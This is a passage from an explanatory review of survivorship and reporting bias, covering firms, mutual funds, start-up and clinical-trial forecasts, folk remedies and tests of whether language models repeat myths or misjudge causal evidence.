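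A general belief that science succeeds would not explain all of GPT-4o's answers either, because the model leaned strongly towards "no" on a set of yes-or-no forecasting questions in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026). It was right on 19% of the questions whose answer was yes and 77% of those whose answer was no. GPT-5.4 leaned moderately towards "yes" and was right on 64% and 40%, respectively. After correction for these leanings, all six models in the comparison scored close to chance. The direction of the leaning therefore depends on the model and the task.

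To keep models from relying on remembered results, *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about trials whose results are not yet public. The team searches the web, including news, blogs and company accounts, and drops any trial with even a partial result from before the deadline. A researcher spent two to four hours checking each of 50 selected trials and found no such results for 49. The other was doubtful because its lead investigator had posted a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

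On the first two sets of questions, simple statistical methods did about as well as language models and sometimes better. Showing the models similar completed trials gave small and inconsistent gains. This resembles Lee's second proposed test, but Lee wanted to compare showing successful trials with showing failed ones, and Wang and colleagues did not do that. They also score only trials whose results appear during a three-month window, so trials that never report results are excluded.

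*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, 2026) comes closest to what Lee had in mind. Koyun used results that researchers had posted on the US registry ClinicalTrials.gov, whether or not a journal had published them. Given a trial's registered plan, the models predicted the difference between the treated and comparison groups. For outcomes such as recovery or death, the test covered 878 comparisons from 655 trials.

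Claude Sonnet 5's predictions had 57% less squared error than a forecast of the average effect every time. Koyun then hid the name and description of the treatment, and the reduction was still 46%. Most of the model's accuracy therefore came from knowing the disease, the outcome and the type of comparison, and not from knowing the drug. The measure Koyun proposes is the share of the remaining error that the model removes once it learns the treatment:

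1 − (1 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.20

That figure probably understates what the model knows about drugs, since it can often infer the treatment from the rest of the plan. Even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 guessed the class of drug correctly 45% of the time from plans with the treatment hidden. Some of Sonnet's knowledge may be memory of the trials themselves, because its training data is recent enough that it could have read about every trial in this test. On the 217 comparisons from after Llama 3.1 70B's training data ended, that model's score by the same measure was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.12).

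Sonnet was also overconfident. The ranges it gave were meant to contain the result 90% of the time but did so only 70% of the time. Koyun scored the size of the errors but not their direction, so the results do not show whether the model overestimated how well the drugs would work.

None of these studies carries out Lee's test as proposed. Koyun has released the models' individual predictions, though, and someone could use them to calculate the average error in each direction after reversing the sign for outcomes such as death, where a lower number is better. Even this calculation would leave out many failures. As Koyun notes, researchers have posted results for only a minority of the trials due to report them, and the reporting rate depends heavily on the sponsor.

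## Success stories and the failures that leave no account

In *De Natura Deorum*, a dialogue about the gods from 45 BC, Cicero tells a story about the atheist Diagoras. A friend pointed to some pictures as evidence that the gods look after people. Sailors had given them as thank-offerings after making vows to the gods in a storm and coming safely to port. Diagoras replied that there were no pictures of those who had drowned.

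Some of the drowned had presumably made vows too. To judge whether vows help, the friend would have to compare how often sailors survived with and without vows. Diagoras makes a similar comparison in another of Cicero's stories, in which a frightened crew blames a storm on his presence. He points to other ships struggling on the same course and asks whether each has a Diagoras on board.

When publication bias keeps a study out of print, the researcher can still be asked about it, but in survivorship bias the failure removes the person or company that would have reported it. If an action ruins everyone it harms, only the people it did not harm are left to describe trying it.

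Their accounts can all be accurate. *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) uses a tale about shipwrecked sailors who said dolphins had pushed them to an island. The dolphins in the tale push swimmers in every direction, and only those who happen to reach land come home to talk about it.

### Bold and cautious firms

The management researcher Jerker Denrell argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that managers have the same problem when they learn from other companies. Many failed companies no longer exist, and business books and the press concentrate on the successful ones. Risky practices can therefore look profitable even if they make no difference to average performance.

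Suppose 100 cautious firms each earn 5. Of 100 bold firms, 50 earn 20, and the other 50 lose 10 and close.

| | Firms at the start | Firms that close | Average profit, all firms | Average profit, survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Bold | 100 | 50 | 5 | 20 |

Boldness makes no difference on average, but among the survivors it seems to add 15. An author who studied the 50 most profitable firms would find that every one of them was bold. The size of the error is:

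overstatement = share of firms that closed × (survivors' average − closed firms' average)

For the bold firms, this is 0.5 × (20 − (−10)) = 15.

The survivors average a profit of 20 no matter how much the failed firms lost, so those losses can't be inferred from the survivors' profits. If each failed firm had lost 40 instead of 10, the bold firms would have averaged −10, and boldness would have been a bad policy. If the failed firms had broken even, the bold firms would have averaged 10, and boldness would have been a good policy.

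Survivorship can also make luck look like skill. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that it can make investment funds' past returns appear to predict their future ones. For example, suppose the bold firms face the same even odds again in a second year. Of the 50 that start the year, 25 earn 20 again and 25 lose 10 and close. Every bold firm still in business has now earned 20 twice, which looks like skill, although the 50 firms averaged only 5 in the second year.

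### Funds that close

Researchers can measure survivorship bias in mutual funds, which pool investors' money, because the funds report their returns until they close. In *Survivorship Bias and Mutual Fund Performance*, Elton, Gruber and Blake (1996) followed every fund that existed at the end of 1976. When one fund merged into another, they used the merger terms to calculate what its investors received. The funds that disappeared had tended to perform poorly.

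In *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, Carhart (1997) estimates that leaving out funds that have closed inflates annual performance by between zero and two percentage points, and cites other researchers' estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points. In a later paper with the same title, Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002) found that the bias grew from 0.07 points a year in one-year samples to 1 point a year in samples longer than 15 years. An extra point a year for 15 years would overstate an investor's final wealth by about 15%.

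Dimensional's *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* gives more recent figures for US funds whose managers pick stocks. From 1991 to 2020, the median surviving fund trailed the return expected for its level of risk by 0.84 points a year. With closed funds included, the median shortfall was 1.44 points. (Dimensional manages funds itself, so it has a commercial interest in how its rivals look.)

These errors are much smaller than the 15-point error in the example because a fund that closes has usually done only somewhat worse than the others. If a third of funds close and they trail the survivors by 3 points a year, the formula gives an overstatement of 1 point a year.

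Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues also found that studying only surviving funds weakened the evidence that good performance lasts, whereas in Brown and colleagues' examples doing so strengthened that evidence. The difference depends on what makes funds close. Suppose each year is good or bad at random, and a fund closes after two bad years in a row. Every survivor with a bad first year must have had a good second year, while only half of those with a good first year did. Poor funds would seem to recover, although nothing about them had changed. To correct for missing failures, a reader therefore needs to know why they disappeared as well as how many did.

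### Failures that other people record

Some failures do leave a written record. Air accident investigators reconstruct crashes that killed everyone on board, with help from flight recorders built to survive the impact. Companies that file for bankruptcy have to disclose their debts and assets, and some founders publish post-mortems. A language model's training text can therefore include many accounts of failure as well as success.

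These records have the opposite bias. In the example, the bankruptcy files would describe 50 bold firms and no cautious ones, so someone who read only the files would think boldness always fails. A reader who had all 50 success stories and all 50 files could calculate the true average of 5. But if only ten of the failed firms left an account, pooling all 60 accounts would give an average of 15, three times the true figure.

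Knowing the closure rate would solve this. If half of bold firms close, the reader can give successes and failures equal weight:

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−10) = 5

Ten post-mortems would then be enough if those ten firms were typical. Official statistics track how many businesses close, but not usually how boldly they behaved. In the example, 50 of the 200 firms closed, or 25%. A reader who applied that rate to the bold firms would put their average at 12.5.

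The ten firms may not be typical either. A founder with investors and a following has more reason to publish a post-mortem than the owner of a corner shop does. People also describe the same behaviour differently once they know how it turned out. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), Denrell says we tend to call a decision "visionary" if it worked and "reckless" if it did not. A model using both kinds of account might attribute success to vision and failure to recklessness, even though the firms had done the same thing. Business plans and share prospectuses would help, because companies write them before anyone knows the outcome.

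### Forecasts for start-ups

If models take success stories at face value, they should predict success for too many start-ups. In *SSFF*, Wang, Ihlamur and Alican (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a short description of each of 50 start-ups and its founders. The model predicted that 47 would succeed, but only ten had. Wang and colleagues think it gave too much weight to the founders' claims. The best version of their own system, which added other prediction methods and web searches, was 50% accurate, while predicting failure every time would have been 80% accurate.

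A much larger test gave mixed results. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) compiled anonymised career histories of 9,000 founders, mostly in the United States. It counted a founder as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, or was sold or listed on a stock exchange at a value above that. Of the founders in the test, 9% had succeeded, compared with 1.9% in reality. The first column of figures below follows from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

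| Model | Founders it expected to succeed | Share of those who did |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 38% |
| o3 | 1.5% | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 59% |

Six of the nine models predicted fewer successes than there were. That doesn't make them pessimistic, because a forecaster who predicts success only when it is more likely than not will rarely predict it for start-ups. But more than half of that forecaster's predictions of success should be right, and only GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 met that standard. The other seven predicted success too readily, Gemini 2.5 Flash by far the most. The models were presumably trained on many of the same success stories, so the stories alone can't explain why their predictions differ so much.

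GPT-4o predicted success for 94% of the start-ups in Wang and colleagues' test but for only 5% of the founders in Chen and colleagues' test. Wang and colleagues included a description of the business, while Chen and colleagues gave only the founder's background. This fits the idea that the sales pitch made the model's predictions more optimistic, although differences between the two teams' instructions may also have affected the answers.

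The share of start-ups that succeed also changes with the market, so a language model trained mostly on text about a boom could overestimate start-ups' chances afterwards. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) covers 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where companies present new products. Only 0.78% led to a Series A, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital, within 18 months. The share was about 1.3% for launches in 2020, during a boom in venture capital, and 0.5% for launches in 2022. Three Gemini models, given only figures such as votes and rankings, were worse than a simple statistical model at ranking the launches by their chance of funding, but that comparison does not show whether they overestimated how many would succeed.

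All these tests have gaps too. The founders in *VCBench* had already raised at least $100,000, so the test leaves out everyone who never found an investor. Chen and colleagues add that their sources cover technology companies and well-known founders better than self-funded firms. In *PHBench*, about 80% of launches with a working website had no match in Crunchbase, a database of company funding. Ihlamur and colleagues counted these as failures, though they acknowledge that some had raised money.

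### Trading in companies that lasted

Stock-market studies often leave out failed companies, which causes survivorship bias. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance and found that only 1.2% mentioned this bias. They suggest that models may also acquire it in training, because people write more about large companies that survived. In support, they cite a finding that models tend to favour large companies' shares when the evidence conflicts. But large companies can be safer investments, so this preference may be partly justified.

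The way researchers test trading systems shows clearer evidence of bias. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, re-examined FinMem and FinAgent, which use a language model to decide each day whether to buy, hold or sell a stock. The systems' developers had tested them over six months on five or six stocks. Li and colleagues built FINSABER, a testing framework that covers 2004 to 2024 and uses lists of the companies in the S&P 500 share index at the time, including those that later left the stock market.

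A researcher who tests a system on companies that are famous today is choosing stocks that have already done well. Buying and holding Tesla, Netflix, Amazon and Microsoft, four favourites of earlier studies, returned about 22% a year on average over the years available, compared with 6.7% for stocks picked at random from the historical lists.

The table shows how the two systems did on the randomly picked stocks. The Sharpe ratio is the return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much the returns fluctuate.

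| Strategy | Return per year | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

When FinAgent traded stocks that had recently risen, it earned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for buying and holding, but its Sharpe ratio was lower. The models' training data may have included text about some of these price movements, which should have helped them.

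Li and colleagues restored the delisted companies and changed the choice of stocks at the same time, so their results do not show how much leaving those companies out had contributed to the systems' apparent advantage. To isolate that effect, someone would have to run the same systems over the same years with and without the delisted companies. The advantage had already faded in an earlier step, when they extended the test period but kept the four famous stocks. Over those longer periods, the two systems clearly led on annual returns only for Tesla. Some of the original gains shrank even without a longer period. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla over six months in which the stock fell 20%. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on the same dates, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with GPT-4o.

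### Advice from successes alone

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested more directly whether models notice that failures are missing. They asked 20 models to imagine being a manager who had to pick good candidates of some kind, such as suppliers or projects. In one version of the question, the model learned how common a trait was among both good and bad candidates. Both figures were between 90% and 95%, so the trait was nearly useless for telling them apart. In the other version, the model saw only the figure for good candidates. Each time it rated the trait's importance on a seven-point scale, and the score was:

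(rating with successes only − rating with both) ÷ the higher of the two ratings

A model that raised its rating from 1 to 5 would score 0.8. The average was 0.41. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and the largest Llama 3.1 model 0.82, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and several small models scored close to zero.

However, a high score doesn't always indicate a mistake. The two figures together show that the trait is useless, but the first alone leaves open that it might be useful, so a model given only the first can reasonably rate it somewhat higher. A low score can also come from bad reasoning, because a model that calls the trait important even when given both figures will score near zero. That may be why GPT-3.5 Turbo appears less biased than GPT-4o. A fairer test would let the model answer that it can't tell, or ask for the missing figure. All 20 models are also now old.

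None of these studies tests whether success stories in a model's training make its advice worse. A researcher could test this with the bold and cautious firms, replacing boldness with an invented business practice so that nothing in the model's earlier training bears on it. One copy of the model would train on the histories of all 200 firms, and a second on those of the 150 survivors. A third would train on the survivors' histories plus a separate document stating that half of the firms that adopted the practice had closed, with average losses of 10. The researcher would ask each copy how much the practice adds to a firm's expected profit. The correct answer is zero. If the second copy answered 15 and the third answered zero, the success stories would have misled the model, but it could correct for them when given the closure rate. If both answered 15, the third copy would have learned the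 closure rate without using it.

Lee's proposed test using clinical trials could be adapted to real companies. A researcher would take every business registered in one place in a given year, including corner shops, and remove the names so that a model could not recall them. The model would see only what was known at the start and estimate the chance that each business would still be open five years later. For half of the businesses, the researcher would instead ask for the chance that it had closed, because many models overestimate whichever outcome they are asked about.

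## Folk remedies, superstitions and illusory causes

Researchers have tried to explain why useless cold remedies keep a good reputation by studying how remedies spread and how people judge whether a remedy worked. Survivorship bias can't explain it, because few people die from taking a useless cold remedy.

### How a useless remedy can outspread a cure

*From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft* (Tanaka, Kendal and Laland, 2009) models how a remedy spreads when sick people copy one another. Observers in the model adopt any remedy they see someone using, regardless of how well it works. The paper defends this assumption by listing what an observer would need to know to judge a remedy, such as whether the other person has the same illness and whether they would have recovered anyway. But users in the model do judge the remedy by their own progress, and they are more likely to give it up if they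 recover slowly.

In the simplest version, each person falls ill once and uses the remedy only while ill. Leaving out deaths, which are rare in the model, the average number of people who copy each user is:

converts per user = converts per month of illness ÷ (recovery rate + abandonment rate)

A good remedy shortens the illness, so fewer people see it in use, but it also gives users less reason to abandon it, which increases the number who see it. Suppose a sick person using a remedy converts two others a month, and an untreated illness lasts two months on average, which is a recovery rate of 0.5 per month. The table compares three remedies, first among patient users and then among impatient ones, who give up 20 times as readily.

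| Remedy | Recovery rate | Abandonment rate (patient) | Converts | Abandonment rate (impatient) | Converts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the recovery rate | 0.25 | 0.2 | 4.4 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Triples the recovery rate | 1.5 | 0.006 | 1.3 | 0.12 | 1.2 |

A remedy spreads only if each user converts more than one other person. All three remedies spread among patient users, the harmful one fastest, but only the cure spreads among impatient users. Tanaka and colleagues suggest that people are slow to give up a remedy when social norms favour it or when it took effort to learn.

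Cures do better in the model if people keep recommending them after they recover, because a quick recovery then doesn't end the display. They also do better for illnesses that come back, since the user displays the remedy again with each relapse, though a remedy that also prevents relapses loses some of this advantage. The model therefore predicts that useless remedies will do best for illnesses that people have once, when they use the remedy only while sick. Tanaka and colleagues did not test this prediction on real remedies.

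The same mechanism could affect written records. Someone whose cough lasts two months has more chances to mention a syrup online than someone cured in two days. But many testimonials come from people who have already recovered, which in the model favours remedies that work.

### Who writes the review

De Barra and colleagues concluded that people write more reviews when a treatment has gone well, and measured the effect by comparing reviews with research data. For the low-carbohydrate Atkins diet, they compared Amazon reviews of the diet book with clinical trials whose participants had received the book. After six months, the reviewers reported an average loss of about 25 kg, compared with about 7 kg in the trials. In the one trial whose team shared individual results, 19 of 71 participants (27%) had lost at least 10 kg by six months, while 64 of 69 reviewers (93%) said they had.

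If the reviewers were otherwise like the trial's participants, these figures show how strongly success encouraged people to write:

(64 ÷ 5) ÷ (19 ÷ 52) ≈ 35

A dieter who lost 10 kg would have been about 35 times as likely to post a review as one who did not. The true ratio is probably lower, because the reviewers differed from the trial participants. The trial enrolled only women before menopause, and some reviewers may have had more weight to lose. Reviewers who described six months on a diet had also kept to it that long, whereas the trial may have weighed people who had stopped. Fake reviews are a less likely explanation. De Barra and colleagues expected these to cluster at certain times, such as after a new edition, but the gap between the reviews and the trial was similar in all ten periods they examined between 1996 and 2012.

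The bias was much smaller for four herbal and vitamin pills that are supposed to help women conceive. There is no strong evidence that the pills work, so de Barra and colleagues compared the pills' reviewers with women in a German study who were trying to conceive. In the first menstrual cycle, 53% of the reviewers became pregnant, compared with 38% of the women in the study. If the pills do nothing, the same calculation implies that women who conceived were about 1.8 times as likely to write a review as women who didn't. That figure is probably too low, because the German study excluded couples with fertility problems and taught women to identify their most fertile days, while many of the reviewers had already been trying for a year.

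In three further experiments, de Barra and colleagues asked about 100 people each time to choose between two diets. Each diet came with three reviews, either typical ones from Amazon or ones selected and edited to match research results. People strongly preferred the diet with the typical reviews. They still did when the two sets reported similar weight loss and differed only in how positive they were. When the sets were equally positive and differed only in the weight lost, people showed no preference. Warning people that reviewers exaggerate how much weight they lost might therefore do little good.

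De Barra and colleagues prove that the bias can inflate some remedies more than others, so that for any treatment there can be a strictly worse one that looks better because of who reports. Suppose two remedies each help 75% of patients. The other 25% stay the same with the first remedy and get worse with the second. If people who get worse say nothing and everyone else reports, the first remedy has a 75% success rate in the reviews and the second has 100%. Even with unlimited honest reviews, a reader would choose the worse remedy.

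The proof also covers patients who did not report their outcomes because they died. De Barra and colleagues suggest that bloodletting may have looked effective partly because it killed the frailest patients, leaving survivors who were healthier than patients who were not bled.

Stories also change as people retell them. Psychologists study this by having one person read a story and write it down from memory for the next. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield adapted the method to an early version of ChatGPT, which retold stories and then retold its own versions. Like people, it tended to preserve negative, threatening and social details, as well as details that fitted gender stereotypes or defied biology. The experiments measured which details survived, not whether the model treated them as true, and they are now mainly of historical interest. A frightening story about a remedy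 could survive retelling better than an accurate account of its dull results.

### The comparison that testimonials leave out

Contingency, the difference an action makes to how often an outcome occurs, has a standard formula:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose 40 of 100 patients who take a pill recover, and so do 40 of 100 who don't take it. Then ΔP = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0, and the records provide no evidence that the pill works. If 60 of the patients who took the pill had recovered, ΔP would be 0.20. A negative value would suggest that the pill hinders recovery.

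Psychologists test whether people use this comparison by showing them such records, usually 20 to 100 patients one at a time, and then asking how effective the pill is on a scale from 0 to 100. People often rate a useless pill well above zero, which psychologists call the illusion of causality. Helena Matute and colleagues, who reviewed this research in 2015, summarized the everyday reasoning behind the illusion: "I take the pill. I happen to feel better. Therefore, it works" (quoted in Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025, *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*).

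That reasoning uses only the patients who took the pill and recovered. To calculate ΔP, a reader also needs to know how many took it and stayed ill, how many recovered without it, and how many neither took it nor recovered. Testimonials mostly come from the first group. If 80% of patients take a popular remedy and 80% recover whether or not they take it, 64 out of every 100 will take it and recover, and only four will do neither. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes one theory that people can infer a link between two things simply because both are common.

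People can fall for the illusion that a pill works without taking it themselves. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), a research review, reports that when watching is enough to produce the illusion, personal involvement does not make the connection seem stronger. This matters for language models, which only read about remedies.

Even a correctly calculated ΔP can mislead if the two groups differ. If sicker patients are more likely to take a pill that works, those who take it may recover at the same rate as those who don't, and ΔP will be zero.

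### Do models repeat known myths?

Researchers have tested separately whether language models reject familiar myths and whether they judge new evidence correctly. A model might repeat a myth because it has read it many times, yet judge new patient records correctly. A model that has read the corrections to every famous myth could reject them all and still judge a useless new pill effective.

Two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether people or language models are more likely to accept familiar myths. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) used 50 statements from a 2009 book, such as that we use only 10% of our brains. Several are about causes, including the claim that playing classical music to infants makes them more intelligent. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) compared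 three models with 178 people in Spain on statements about autism, such as "Autistic people have no empathy".

| | Psychology myths | Autism myths |
|---|---|---|
| Statements | 50, all classed as false | 28, of which 18 are false |
| How people answered | Believed or not | Five-point scale of agreement |
| How models answered | True or false | Percentage of agreement |
| Models | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 | GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, as of May 2025 |
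| People's reported error rate | 51% and 63% in two sets of results | 36% |
| Models' reported error rate | 8% to 24% | 42% to 49% |

Every statement on the psychology test counts as false, so a model that tends to answer "false" can score well without knowing any psychology. The test also counts some debatable claims as myths, such as "Intelligence tests are biased against certain groups", so a model that accepted 8% of the statements may have made fewer than four real mistakes.

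The studies also drew on different groups of people. The human answers in the psychology study came from earlier research, some of it on psychology students. In the autism study, almost 89% of participants had a university degree or postgraduate education, and about 20% had a close relationship with an autistic person, so they probably knew more about autism than the general public does.

The autism study's scoring is a more serious problem. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel counted people as believing a myth only if they agreed or strongly agreed with it. A person who mildly disagreed added no error, but a model that expressed 20% agreement apparently added a fifth of an error, so a cautious model would look worse than an equally cautious person.

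The reported human error rate of 36% also doesn't match the paper's results for each statement. On average, about 22% of people agreed with each myth and about 28% failed to agree with each fact, which gives an error rate of roughly 24%. The reported figure may instead be the average agreement with all the statements, true and false, which is 37% across the 26 different statements. If so, it counts agreement with a true statement as an error, and someone who answered everything correctly would get an error rate of 36%, because ten of the 28 statements are true. The paper doesn't give the models' answers to each statement, so readers can't check whether the models' scores have the same problem. The paper is therefore weak evidence that models know less about autism than people do.

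Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel report that the models did better on myths that scientific writing has clearly refuted, such as the claim that screens cause autism, than on claims about social and emotional life, such as empathy. This would fit the view that models correct a myth when careful writers have rejected it in print, but the size of the difference is hard to judge without the individual answers.

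In the psychology study, Koopman and Zuccon asked each model to explain in a passage why a statement was a myth, then repeated the true-or-false question with that passage in the prompt. Three of the four models then rejected every myth, and GPT-4o accepted 8%. When the models wrote passages supporting the myths instead, acceptance rose to 65% for Llama 3.3, 51% for Gemini and 41% for GPT-4o, while Llama 4 accepted only 4%. The models could argue both sides, as one would expect if their training text contained both the myths and the corrections, and the side they took depended partly on the prompt. Models also tended to accept more myths when the user wrote "I truly believe" before the statement.

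### False beliefs inside a question

People who hold a false belief rarely ask whether it is true and instead ask questions that take it for granted. *Cancer-Myth* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 70-year-old woman with advanced lymphoma whose companions have told her that doctors will not treat it. Her child asks a language model what to expect. The model describes care that keeps a dying patient comfortable, but does not mention that doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it.

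Zhu and colleagues collected 994 myths about cancer to build their test. They used language models to turn the myths into patients' questions, and kept the questions that another run of the model answered without noticing the false belief. Cancer doctors checked these and approved 585. In the first version of the study, in April 2025, no model fully corrected the false belief more than 30% of the time. The current version includes newer models. On the project's website, *Cancer-Myth*, GPT-5 scores 42.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 41.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 40.0%. GPT-4o corrected 5.8%.

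As with TruthfulQA, the researchers selected questions that models had failed, so these scores do not mean that GPT-5 misses more than half of patients' false beliefs. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to select the questions, and more than half of the candidates came from the runs with GPT-4o, which helps to explain its very low score. In a smaller test with 25 real questions from patients, doctors who did not know who had written each answer gave GPT-4 Turbo an average of 4.13 out of 5, compared with 3.20 for the licensed social workers who had originally answered the questions. However, the doctors noticed that the models often left false assumptions uncorrected.

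Real questions do contain such assumptions. *MedRedFlag* (2026) collected 1,103 patient questions that required a doctor to redirect the patient, and found 1,875 false assumptions in them, with up to five in a single question.

About 12% of the *Cancer-Myth* questions involve a mistaken cause. In one, a patient was diagnosed with breast cancer five years ago and had six rounds of chemotherapy. The patient now has severe knee pain and asks when "this chemotherapy pain" will end, though it may have another cause. More capable models tended to do better on these questions than on ones that falsely assume treatment options are limited or side effects are inevitable.

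A simple remedy would be to warn the model to look for false assumptions. When Zhu and colleagues used an automated method to find a good warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 41% to 88%. But on 150 questions that doctors had confirmed were free of false assumptions, its accuracy fell from 96% to 68%, because it began to object to true statements. Accuracy on these questions fell even more, from 90% to 35%, with a system that added a monitoring agent to a team of GPT-4o agents. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports a similar problem in ordinary question answering when a model checks assumptions unreliably.

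The warning made the model more likely to treat any question's assumptions as false, rather than better at telling true assumptions from false ones. A model that discounted all testimonials equally would have the same problem, because some remedies work.

### The pill test on language models

Tests on common myths mostly measure whether a model has learned published corrections. Nobody has published a correction for a remedy that appeared last week, so a model has to work out from the evidence whether the remedy helps.

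Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave three models a written version of the psychologists' pill test. They generated 1,000 sets of records for 20 to 100 patients, showing who took the treatment and who recovered. In every set, the recovery rate was meant to be the same with and without treatment. Some treatments and diseases were invented, some had labels such as "Medicine Y", and others were real, including acupuncture and paracetamol. The prompt asked the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment from 0 to 100, replying only with the number.

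In the 2025 paper, Carro and colleagues repeated the test ten times for each set of records. The table gives the results from both papers.

| Model | Average rating (2024) | Ratings of zero (2024) | Average rating (2025) | Ratings of zero (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.2 | 0% | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 12.1% | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 28.5% | 33.1 | 20.5% |

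The second paper reuses the first's averages as its results at the models' default settings, so it extends the original experiment and is not an independent replication.

Both papers are too strict in treating zero as the correct answer and any higher rating as a sign of the illusion. In one set of records that the 2025 paper prints in full, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did three of the six who did not. (The paper's summary of this example gives different numbers, but the recovery rates are equal there too.) ΔP is zero, but six untreated patients are too few to show what happens without the medicine. A reader who started with no idea of either recovery rate, but was sure that the medicine did no harm, would expect it to raise the recovery rate by about 15 percentage points.

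Prior knowledge also matters when the treatment is real. Paracetamol reduces fever, and a doctor who saw equal recovery rates with and without it among 32 patients would not conclude that it was useless. But the models were asked for a rating "based on this information", and they rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as highly as real ones, so prior knowledge of real drugs can't explain most of the result.

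The scale may have raised the ratings. The prompt defined 50 as "quite effective" and gave no way to answer that the records were inconclusive. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers, and they had no human participants for comparison. They suggest adding treatments that help and treatments that harm, which would make the ratings much easier to interpret. If GPT-4o mini gave 75 to a useless pill and 95 to an excellent one, its ratings would reflect the records but be too high overall. If it gave 75 to both, it would be ignoring the comparison.

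None of these objections justifies GPT-4o mini's average of 75, which is halfway between "quite" and "totally" effective. But the models had to reply with a single number, which left them no room to count the patients in each group and may have hurt their accuracy. The experiment shows that these three models gave poor quick judgements, but they may still have been able to make the comparison.

The 2024 paper's test of superstitions has a similar difficulty. Each prompt described a common belief, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and then gave two testimonials. The misfortune appeared to begin before the supposed cause in one testimonial and had a more plausible explanation in the other. The models estimated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. GPT-4o mini's average answer was 57, Claude's was 27 and Gemini's was 14.

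Carro and colleagues again count any answer above zero as an illusion, but they ask only for P(outcome | action), the first term of ΔP. If breaking a mirror has no effect, the right answer is how often people have that kind of bad luck anyway, which for ordinary misfortunes is well above zero. To detect a superstition, they would also have to ask how likely the bad luck is when nobody breaks a mirror, and compare the two answers.

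The models did better in a third test, which did not need a rating. They wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about coincidental correlations, such as one between clean air in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. In the role of a journalist, GPT-4o mini claimed or suggested a cause in 35% of its headlines, Gemini in 29% and Claude in 17.5%. Carro and colleagues cite an earlier study that found this mistake in 22% of press releases written by people. The two studies used different abstracts, so the comparison is rough, but it does not suggest that models are generally much worse than people at separating correlation from cause.

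### Patterns in newer models

The only published results for the pill test are from those three models, all now old. Mai and colleagues ran related tests on nine models, the newest being GPT-5.2, and on 100 people per test. In one test, participants read 39 statements about two communities of animals. Community A had done 18 good things and 8 bad ones, and community B had done 9 good things and 4 bad ones, so 69% of each community's actions were good. Participants then had to choose a teammate from one of the communities.

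People chose the smaller group 46% of the time, close to an even split. The nine models chose it 15% of the time on average, and GPT-5.2 chose it 12% of the time. Mai and colleagues interpret this as an illusory link between the larger group and good behaviour.

However, choosing the larger group can be reasonable. A common way to allow for small samples is to add one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act to each record. The larger group's estimated rate is then 19 out of 28, or 67.9%, and the smaller group's is 10 out of 15, or 66.7%. The difference is tiny, but someone who must choose one group and wants the better odds should always choose the larger one, and by that standard the models did better than the people.

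Mai and colleagues found better evidence of a mistake in a second version of the test. They changed the larger group's record to 16 good acts and 8 bad ones, which made the smaller group slightly better even after the same correction. GPT-5.2 still chose the smaller group only 31% of the time, and GPT-4o only 22%. When the records were equally long, GPT-5.2 usually chose the group with the higher share of good acts. It could evidently use the proportions, but a longer record often outweighed them. This could lead models to favor a popular remedy over an obscure one that works slightly better, because the popular one has a longer record.

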